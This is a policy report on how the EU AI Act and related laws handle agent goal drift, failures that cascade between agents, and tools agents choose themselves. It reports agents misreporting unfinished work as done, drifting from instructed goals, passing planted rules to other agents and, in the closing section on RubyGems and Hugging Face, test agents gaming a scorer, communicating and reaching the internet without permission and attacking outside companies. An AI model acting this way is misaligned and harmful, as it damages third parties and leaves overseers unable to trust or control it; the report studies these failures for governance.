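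## An agent whose behaviour or goal changes after approval

An email assistant that remembers earlier cases may begin to handle new ones differently. Privacy law covers the memory's contents, but the change in behaviour is a problem for product law. The provider of a high-risk AI system assesses it before sale, and if the system then changes, the assessment may no longer be accurate. Researchers have measured one such change, called goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal.

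### Goal drift in a simulated stock market

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund. Each model had standing instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then traded in a simulated market for a series of quarters, while news stories and emails from stakeholders pushed it towards a rival goal, such as profit. None of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

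The drift score is the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invests that way in a run under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. Zero means no drift and 1 is the maximum. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how much the models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. When the instructions added that this was the model's only goal, drift under pressure almost disappeared.

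In a harder version of the test, the model had to seek profit, detect when it had reached a target and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. It was much weaker when they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the record explains little of it. Drift was stronger when they replaced the model's own earlier replies with nonsense, which suggests that models copy patterns in their own record. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a short test before sale would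 miss drift that appears only once an agent has a long record to copy.

### Whether newer models drift less

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All five kept to the goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The newer models did less well when they took over a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal, but in the longest test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. A company that installs a better model in its agent but keeps the old records could therefore pass the drift on to the new model.

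Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where most of them recovered better. The models were instructed to put insured patients first and then pressured to put the sickest first. The score measures departure from instructions, not harm, so a model that put the sickest first would count as drifting even though it behaved more humanely.

Coding agents can drift in the same way. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a rule to follow through 12 programming tasks, and put arguments against it in the code comments. In one experiment, the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly drifted towards security and privacy.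 Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way in one experiment, and exported personal records it was instructed to anonymise. Saebo and colleagues conclude that companies cannot rely on an initial compliance check.

Newer models seem to drift less under simple pressure, and several of those tested in 2026 already have successors. But these tests lasted dozens of steps, whereas a recruitment agent may make thousands of decisions. The researchers also chose situations with two clearly opposed goals.

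### Teams of agents and lasting memory

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a way to monitor drift in systems where several agents work together. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four groups, with 1 meaning perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent responses | 30% | Whether equivalent requests get similar answers |
| Use of tools | 25% | Whether the agent uses its tools in the same order |
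| Coordination | 25% | How often the agents agree |
| Limits on behaviour | 20% | How often people have to step in |

An agent's first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index covers 50 interactions at a time and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three such periods in a row. Rath distinguishes three kinds of drift. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the original task. In coordination drift, the agents stop working well together. In behavioural drift, an agent develops habits that nobody planned.

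Rath reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems completed 50.6 percent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 percent for stable ones. However, all 847 workflows were simulated. Rath modelled how agents based on GPT-4 and Claude might behave rather than observing real ones, so the figures depend on the model's assumptions. Nannini and colleagues overstate the study when they call it empirical and cite it as proof that drift is measurable. Rath, who invented the index, also has not settled on one definition of drift, and uses cut-offs of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70 in different parts of the analysis.

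Tests on real models give better evidence that memory can change an agent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that saved lessons from harmless tasks in a simulated household. Every 20 steps, the researchers tried to make the agents act unsafely and measured how often this worked. The success rate rose sharply at first, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that accumulated memory weakened agents' safety behaviour, and that a specific incident can set off the change. In Rath's simulations, by contrast, long-term memory made agents more stable, which is another reason to be cautious about the figures from those simulations.

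New tools can also change an agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that keep adding tools to their own set as they try to improve. A provider's assessment of an agent with ten tools does not cover the agent after it adds four more.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system after sale or first use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law then treats the modified system as a new one, so the provider must assess it again.

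If a system continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

The definition sets no numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0 percent of cases before retraining and 10.8 percent afterwards. The paper leaves open the legal question of whether even a drop that large requires a new assessment.

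The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, contains an older test for software. The guide is not binding, but Nannini and colleagues note that market surveillance authorities rely on it heavily. Under its 2022 edition, a software change creates a new product if all three of these conditions are met:

- The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate.
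- The nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased.
- Someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

Whoever carries out the modification then takes on the manufacturer's duties.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent can change. It can adapt as its provider foresaw, for example by choosing among documented tools. It can learn after sale by updating the model itself. Or it can change in ways nobody planned, because its memory builds up or it finds new uses for its tools. This table applies both tests to each:

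| How the agent changes | AI Act | Blue Guide |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses among tools that the provider tested and documented | Not a substantial modification | Not a new product, because the provider anticipated the change |
| It updates its model using data from customers | Not a substantial modification if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance; otherwise it may be one | Possibly a new product, if the change was unanticipated, the risk has increased and someone supplies the new version |
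| Its memory or new uses of tools gradually alter its decisions | A substantial modification if compliance or purpose is affected, but hard to detect or date | Unclear, because nobody supplies the product again |

Providers have an incentive to document as many future changes as possible, but a vague statement that the agent "will adapt to users" probably does not determine any of them in advance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a stricter approach for an agent that assesses credit. The language model stays fixed, and the agent can change only the software around it, using edits that the provider listed beforehand. An examiner can read that list, but the design has no mechanism for monitoring bias, and a provider that has approved every edit may not have foreseen how the edits will work in combination.

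### Why gradual change is difficult for these tests

When an agent's memory grows by a few notes a day, there is no release date, no decision to release a new version and no obvious earlier version to compare it with. An ordinary software update, such as one from version 2.0 to 2.1, has all three.

If the provider compares the agent each week with the previous week's version, every difference may be too small to matter, even if the agent has changed a great deal over six months. The provider can avoid this by always comparing the agent with the version it assessed. The AI Act's definition supports this approach because it refers to the initial conformity assessment.

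It is also unclear who made the change. Under the AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If an agent's behaviour changes because it learns from recruiters' choices, the maker may blame the employer, and the employer may reply that the maker designed it to learn that way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a customer might exploit this uncertainty by changing a model's behaviour through text prompts and arguing that the system itself had hardly changed, even if the effect was the same as retraining it.

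Nannini and colleagues call the mismatch between discrete updates and continuous change the deepest structural tension in the current rules. This is convincing for the Blue Guide, which is written for cases where somebody supplies a modified product, but less so for the AI Act, whose definition requires only a "change" and can therefore cover the accumulated effect of many small ones. The main difficulty under the AI Act is evidence, since somebody has to show that the agent has changed and when it stopped matching its assessment.

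### A recruitment agent over six months

The figures in this example are invented. In January 2028 a provider starts selling an agent that shortlists or rejects job applicants. In the conformity assessment, specialists disagreed with 8 percent of its decisions, so the provider declares an error rate of 8 percent. The agent stores which applicants recruiters chose to interview. Two employers use it, and specialists review 200 of its decisions at each employer every month.

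The agent stays the same at one employer, but at the other it gradually learns, from recruiters' choices, to reject people who have taken career breaks.

| Month | Errors in 200 decisions, steady agent | Errors in 200 decisions, drifting agent |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 | 14 |
| February | 19 | 17 |
| March | 13 | 15 |
| April | 18 | 19 |
| May | 17 | 18 |
| June | 21 | 21 |

An agent with a constant error rate of 8 percent would average 16 errors in 200 decisions. By chance alone, the number would fall between 9 and 23 in about 19 months out of 20. Every figure in the table is within that range, and the six-month totals are 103 and 104, so nobody could tell from these numbers which agent had drifted.

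Reviewing more decisions would help, but it is expensive. The provider would need to review about 1,500 decisions a month at each employer to have a four-in-five chance of noticing a rise from 8 to 10 percent. The harm is also concentrated in a small group, applicants with career breaks. The drifting agent wrongly rejected 2 of the 20 in January's sample and 7 of the 20 in June's. With so few people, the increase could still be due to chance.

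Comparing saved copies is a much easier way to tell the two agents apart. Suppose the provider keeps a copy of each agent's instructions, tools, memory and model version from January, and another from June. It runs both copies on the same 1,000 test applications, so differences between applicants don't affect the comparison. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the provider also runs the January copy twice to measure how often its answers differ between runs.

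| Comparison | Different decisions, steady agent | Different decisions, drifting agent |
|---|---|---|
| January copy, run twice | 2% | 2% |
| January copy and June copy | 2% | 9% |
| January copy and June copy with January's memory | 2% | 2% |

The steady agent differs from its January copy no more than that copy varies from one run to the next. The drifting agent differs from its January copy far more, and the extra difference disappears when the provider restores the old memory, so the change in memory caused it.

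Logs can then show when the change began and whom it affected. For each decision, they would need to record the model version, the memory entries the agent used, the tools it called, the result and whether a recruiter overruled it. In this case, they might show that in March the agent wrote itself a note that recruiters prefer uninterrupted careers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that someone who inspects only the original event or the final behaviour can miss the change in between. Here, each of the recruiters' choices might have been reasonable on its own, and the monthly error rate looked normal.

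*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's documentation duties into questions for providers. The questions cover the date of each relevant change, the person responsible, the justification, and how the monitoring plan detects drift. The agent's note has a date, but nobody was responsible for it or justified it.

Keeping such records is difficult in practice. If the provider rents its language model, the supplier may update or withdraw it, and the provider can no longer run the January copy. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that changes to outside software can require a new assessment, depending on their effect. Saved memory also contains applicants' personal data, which the provider may have to delete. The AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, so a provider that kept them only for the minimum period would start deleting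 January's logs in July.

With this evidence, the provider could apply the AI Act's definition. The provider may have foreseen that the agent would learn recruiters' preferences, but probably not that it would reject people for career breaks. Many of them are women who took time off to have children, so the change may be discriminatory and affect compliance with the Act's requirements on risk and accuracy. The provider would then have to carry out a new assessment or restore the January memory. Restoring the memory is quicker, but it doesn't help the applicants the agent has already rejected.

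### Whether untraceable drift is already illegal

No article of the AI Act states Nannini and colleagues' conclusion that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot meet its requirements. They infer it mainly from four duties:

- Article 12 requires automatic logs, which must help to identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, including by noticing unexpected performance.
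- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, maintained consistently throughout the system's life.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after sale, to check that the system still complies.

The argument is strongest for Article 12. If an agent's drift leaves no trace in its logs, nobody can use them to identify a substantial modification. The argument is less clear for Article 15, because an agent can change and remain accurate, but a provider that cannot trace the changes will struggle to prove that the agent is still accurate. Article 72 is not an essential requirement, but a provider that ignored it would still break the law.

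The conclusion applies only when changes to the agent are untraceable. It no longer holds if the provider clears the agent's memory after each task, fixes its list of tools or saves its state every week. The Act also requires measures to be appropriate and proportionate. Nannini and colleagues say that providers can comply only by assigning every proposed action a level of human oversight and recording what the responsible person decided. That would be a sensible precaution for an agent that controls a power station, but the Act does not clearly require it for one that sorts job applications.

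They also wrote in April 2026 that this was "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". That is no longer accurate, if it ever was, because the duties on recruitment agents now start in December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not require the maker of a recruitment agent to watch for drift. Employers still have duties under the GDPR and anti-discrimination law, so existing law assigns some responsibility for the behaviour.

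From December 2027, if the argument holds, untraceable drift will be prohibited but hard to verify. The furniture chain's agent, by contrast, broke no rule that anyone had to enforce when it silenced warnings about a failing stock system. For the recruitment agent, the law identifies a responsible provider, but there is no agreed way to check for drift. Nannini and colleagues say that validated methods for measuring drift in systems of several agents do not yet exist. New legislation would not solve that problem, but a technical standard might.

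In the meantime, an authority could still act against a provider that has no adequate logs or monitoring plan, because their absence is itself a breach. It would not have to prove that the agent drifted. The harder case is a provider that has logs but saves too little to reconstruct what the agent was like in January. Without a finished standard, the provider and the authority can reasonably disagree about how much is enough.

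An agent already on sale before that date would probably stay exempt if its behaviour drifted through memory, because nobody would have redesigned it. An agent that an employer bought in 2027 could behave quite differently by 2030, and its maker might still have no duty under the AI Act to notice the change.

### The missing guidance

The July 2026 amendments kept the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on substantial modification (European Commission, *Article 96*). In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would produce guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year.

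In May the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, but they cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). Guidance on what providers of such systems must do was to follow. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI Office was still developing the guidelines on substantial modification. These guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December.

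*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* found no template from US financial supervisors for controlling changes in agents, and the existing guidance assumes that each change to a model produces a distinct version.

The Commission could resolve several of the recruitment provider's problems without amending the Act. It could say that providers should compare an agent with the version they assessed, specify how often they should save its state, and clarify who is responsible when a customer's feedback changes the agent. A provider designing a recruitment agent for sale in December 2027 needs those answers well before then, because it cannot recover a state it did not save.

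## Failures that spread through tools and other agents

A recruitment agent can drift because of its stored memory. An agent can also go wrong because of input from an outside tool or another agent, and it may then pass the error on. A failure that spreads from one agent, tool or organisation to others is called a cascade. Cascades are difficult to address with laws that give each company duties about its own systems, because one company may make the mistake, another may spread it and a third may do the damage.

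### Two weeks with six agents

The study *Agents of Chaos* (not the catalogue of attacks with the same title) looked at agents that deal with many people and with one another. In early 2026 Natalie Shapira and colleagues set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to use, test or try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Shambaugh. They had their own virtual computers, email accounts and lasting memory, and could talk to people and some of the other agents on a chat server. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also write to it.

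Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure. The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners, and carried out most requests that were not obviously harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days after a non-owner started the conversation. Another agent sent a made-up accusation to its whole mailing list.

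The agents also reported finishing work they had not done. One agreed to delete an email containing a secret, but it had no tool to do so. It reset its own mail program instead and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the program. A company that relies on what its agent reports may therefore learn of a reportable event late or not at all.

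In one case, an agent adopted rules that a researcher had planted and shared them with a second agent without being asked. Agents also passed on useful information. One taught another how to download research papers, and one warned another that a researcher's request looked suspicious, which made the second agent more cautious. Blocking communication between agents would have stopped these exchanges too. In another case, two agents correctly agreed that an email was fraudulent, but both had relied on the same weak check, so the second opinion added little.

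One example is enough to show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, and Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate that. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt to break the agents, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the eleven failures and the five cases in which agents resisted. The set-up also made failures more likely, because the agents ran on early-stage software and had unrestricted access to their computers. The finding that agents pass on unsafe habits has the weakest support, because it rests on a single case that a researcher arranged.

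### How far one error travels

Controlled experiments show more clearly how errors spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many of its teammates came to rely on it. In five of the six, every agent did, even in some teams where one agent's job was to review the others' work.

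In two frameworks where a coordinator hands out work, an error that started with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10 to 16 percent of it. Later corrections also had more work to undo. When the researchers intervened at the second step, the team had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with almost four rounds by the sixth step.

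Xie and colleagues explain the spread with a model like those used for infectious diseases. In this model, *β* is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one mistaken teammate in one round. If *m* teammates hold the error, the agent's chance of picking it up from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*m*. In teams where all the agents read one another's messages, the best estimate of *β* was 0.37, so an agent with three mistaken teammates has a 1 − 0.63³, or about 75 percent, chance of picking up the error in a round.

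Agents can also drop an error, with probability *δ* per round. An error that starts small will grow if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *δ*, where *ρ* measures how closely the team is connected. In a team of four agents that all read one another's messages, *ρ* is 3, so *β* × *ρ* is 1.11. The estimate of *δ* for such teams was only 0.025, far below 1.11, so the agents picked up errors easily and rarely dropped them.

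These results are close to a worst case, because the researchers put the error in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents tend to trust. A bare false claim in an ordinary message mostly failed, though in one framework it succeeded in nearly half the runs on one type of task. Xie and colleagues also built a filter that checks claims as they pass between agents, and it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. A company that runs all the agents can install such a filter, but nobody controls all the messages when the agents belong to different companies.

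### Why testing each part is not enough

A provider might respond by testing each agent thoroughly before connecting it to others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will interact. They describe three ways in which a group of agents can fail:

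- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal, but their actions do not fit together.
- Conflict: the agents have partly different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. American drivers move to the right and Indian drivers to the left. Each model would pass a test in its own country, but when simulations put the two on the same road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but a better model that followed the wrong country's rules would have the same problem.

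There is evidence that pricing software at German petrol stations learned to collude by keeping prices high. EU competition law bans price-fixing agreements, but there may be no agreement when programs learn to match each other's prices without any contact. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon accidentally drove each other's prices up until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million.

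*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a failure that can occur within one company's product. A strong model had a weaker helper model read documents and relied on its summary. When the documents contained planted errors, the combined system made more mistakes than the strong model did when it read them itself. The effect grew as the helper got weaker, and disappeared when the helper was as strong as the main model. With clean documents, the failure did not occur for any of the 180 facts tested in each product. A provider that tested only the strong model, or used only clean documents, would miss the failure.

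Even for a single agent, the number of possible sequences soon becomes too large to test. Under the *k^n* formula that Nannini and colleagues use, each extra step multiplies the total by the number of tools:

| Tools | Steps | Possible sequences | Time to test them all at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | About 28 hours |
| 20 | 8 | 25.6 billion | More than 800 years |

Two agents that each have ten tools and take five steps can produce up to 10 billion combinations of tool sequences, before counting the different orders in which the two might act. Whether a sequence causes harm can also depend on which customer's data it uses.

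This argument has limits, because many of the sequences make no sense and software testers have never tried every path through a program. They often test small combinations instead. An agent with 20 tools has only 400 ordered pairs, and testing those could reveal that the energy utility's agent can copy a household's meter readings into a contractor's ticket. Testing pairs would not reveal a problem that needs five steps or involves a tool nobody knew about.

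Better tests of individual agents can also help predict how a team of them will behave. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through a team. The correlation between predicted and actual spread was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. They tested six ways of organising a team, using models from the Qwen family. A provider could use this approach for a team it designed itself, but it would need to know which agents were in it.

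From December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Their technical documentation must also describe how they interact with other AI systems, where applicable. But a conformity assessment covers one provider's system, and nobody has to assess the combined system that forms when several companies' agents interact.

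### A false insolvency notice

Suppose that in December 2026 a data firm with 12 staff runs an agent that collects insolvency notices. The agent confuses two bakeries with similar names and records the wrong one as insolvent, adding a note that the match is uncertain. A food wholesaler with 400 staff uses an agent to check its customers. This agent finds the data firm's service in an online directory, reads the record, leaves out the note and cancels the bakery's flour deliveries. It also reports the insolvency to an agent run by a bank that lends to the bakery. The bank's agent freezes the bakery's credit, and on Friday the bakery cannot pay its staff.

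Details can get lost in this way. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested whether it could still answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Newer models probably lose less, but agents that belong to different companies also cannot see one another's records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 kinds of failure between such agents, including losing a record's history and the limits on what an agent may do.

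Who has to act depends partly on the bakery's legal form:

| Company | If the bakery is a limited company | If the baker is a sole trader |
|---|---|---|
| Data firm | No duty | Must keep the record accurate and pass on corrections (GDPR) |
| Food wholesaler | Must manage risks to its systems, including risks from direct suppliers (NIS2) | The same, plus the GDPR duties |
| Bank | Must manage its technology risks (DORA) | The same, plus the GDPR duties and limits on automated decisions |

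NIS2 covers the wholesaler because food distribution is a listed sector. The directive requires the wholesaler to consider the security of its direct suppliers and service providers, but it is unclear whether these include a data service that its agent used once without a contract. It is also unclear whether the wholesaler has an incident to report, because the false record arguably made its data unreliable but its systems worked as intended.

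For banks, DORA has applied since January 2025 in place of NIS2's rules on managing and reporting these risks, and it reaches further down the supply chain. A bank must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, include certain terms in them and, for its most important functions, consider the risks from subcontractors. But DORA defines these services as ones that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. The wholesaler is not the bank's technology supplier, and the bank has never heard of the data firm. The supply-chain duties in both laws depend on contracts, and the false notice came in a message rather than under one. The bank probably would not have to report the freeze either, because one frozen credit line is far too small to be a major incident under DORA.

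If the baker is a sole trader, the insolvency record is personal data, so the GDPR applies. A company that corrects personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The data firm would have to tell the wholesaler, and the wholesaler would have to tell the bank. None of the other laws requires companies to pass corrections along the chain like this. But someone has to discover the error first, and that will probably be the baker.

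Impact assessments would not help much, because each one covers only the company's own agent. An assessment under the GDPR has to consider who receives the data, but not what the recipients' agents will do with it. From December 2027 the AI Act will also require some deployers, including banks that use AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The bank would assess how its own agent treats borrowers, but it would not have to examine the wholesaler's agent. If the bakery is a limited company, the bank would not have to do this assessment at all.

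*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines who can act in such cases. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on common rules, and the platform's operator may enforce them. On the open internet there may be no common rules, so each company can only check what it receives and limit what its own agent does. The three companies in the bakery case are in this last situation. Reid and colleagues also argue that some failures have no single point of origin, so even complete logs might not show which agent was at fault.

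Businesses spread false rumours about their customers long before they had agents, and a clerk at the wholesaler could have made the same mistake. But the clerk might have phoned the bakery before cancelling its flour, and the error would have taken days to reach the bank. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can spread faster than people can step in.

The bakery case is also still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another, apart from coding agents that create helpers for parts of a task. Companies with customer-facing agents mostly gave them narrow jobs and passed on the full record at each handover. The agents at OpenAI that coordinated during a test in July 2026 were an exception. Legislators therefore have some time to deal with cascades between companies, although the tools for connecting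 agents are already widely available.

### Tools that an agent finds for itself

The wholesaler's agent caused much of the trouble by choosing a data service that nobody at the company had approved. Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers outside tools, but only for high-risk systems and only from December 2027. It requires the system's provider and the supplier of a tool, service or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model.

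Now suppose the bank's agent assesses the creditworthiness of sole traders, which makes it high-risk, and finds the data firm's service while working on a case. The agent's provider and the data firm cannot have negotiated an agreement, because the provider does not know the service exists and the firm does not know a high-risk system is using it. The agent might accept the service's standard terms, but these are unlikely to offer technical access or help with a conformity assessment. Read strictly, Article 25(4) therefore stops a high-risk agent from using any commercial tool that its provider has not arranged in advance.

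The GDPR already has a similar effect, because it requires a controller to have a contract with every processor and to have safeguards in place before sending personal data to many countries outside the EU. An agent that sends a baker's bank statements to a translation service in India has probably broken both rules before anyone at the bank knows.

In a post on the European Law Blog, Jones calls this problem "agentic tool sovereignty". According to Donnelly's *The EU AI Act Bends for Agentic AI*, Jones argues that the Act's compliance framework is "structurally inadequate" for agents that call on other companies' tools across borders without asking anyone. Under the Act, a provider should know what its system consists of before selling it. But an agent that picks its own tools can change its suppliers, and the countries whose laws apply, several times in one task. The provider may find out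 only afterwards, if the agent kept a record.

Donnelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, thinks the Act is flexible enough to remain workable. The most practical reply to Jones is that a provider can limit its agent to a list of approved tools. It can then sign the agreements, check where each supplier sends data and test the tools together before sale. Nannini and colleagues recommend such lists, and the Spanish data protection authority gives similar advice about outside services. A shorter list also makes testing easier, because reducing an agent's tools from 20 to 10 cuts the number of eight-step sequences from 25.6 billion to 100 million.

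This reply is convincing for a bank's credit agent, which can do its job with a dozen known services. It shows that the law is stricter than Jones's phrase suggests, since a high-risk agent that roams freely among commercial tools would break rules that a more limited agent could follow. But an approved list has costs:

- The agent cannot use a better or cheaper service until someone has approved it, and may fail at a task if an approved tool stops working.
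- Somebody has to negotiate and review every agreement. A small provider has little power to obtain technical access from a large cloud company.
- Providers may prefer a few big suppliers that offer ready-made agreements, which would make it harder for small toolmakers to find customers.

The loss would be much greater for a research agent or a personal assistant, which is valuable partly because it finds new sources. Most such agents are not high-risk, so Article 25(4) does not require their providers to accept that loss. The AI Act also does not require the provider of the wholesaler's agent to restrict it to approved tools, though the provider could do so.

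A list of approved tools also covers only those the agent calls directly. An approved data service may be an agent that consults other services, and its owner can change them without telling anyone. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* proposes shifting oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and passes work between them. That layer would be a sensible place to enforce a list or filter out false claims. Within one company it is usually clear who runs this software, but the three companies in the bakery example each had their own.

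For high-risk systems, Article 72(2) of the AI Act fills part of the gap after sale by requiring the provider's monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider of the bank's credit agent might notice that the agent often freezes accounts after messages from other companies' agents, and set it to verify such messages first, which could have saved the baker's wages. But Article 72(2) does not give the provider a right to see the wholesaler's logs, or require the wholesaler or the data firm to explain where the notice came from.

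## Agents under test break into outside companies

The provider of the bank's credit agent will have to monitor it because it is on sale. In 2026 several AI developers learned that their agents had attacked unrelated organisations during training or testing. Some of these agents used models that were not on sale. It is unclear whether any law required the developers to prevent, notice or report the attacks.

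### RubyGems

On 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public registry of software packages written in the programming language Ruby. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) puts the month's total at more than 2,000. The registry's volunteers and staff stopped accepting new users for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026).

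Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the attack to agents that OpenAI was running internally. They found that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys and had run their own code on RubyDoc.info, a separate documentation site. They don't know whether the theft succeeded. They had only the packages the agents left in public, not OpenAI's logs.

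Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds it especially convincing that the packages were collecting the same kind of material as agents that had earlier taken over some disused wikis. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. It has since said that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, but that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. The remaining dispute is about what the agents did there.

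Kitts and colleagues also report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks both possible explanations are bad: either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, or it knew and kept quiet.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. It ran the models without some of the safeguards its public products have, to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

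According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, starting on 10 July. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Before that, one agent had entered a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform.

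Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By then the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

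OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

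Errors in the benchmark made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They were worried about a check that OpenAI had never installed, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in the attack anyway.

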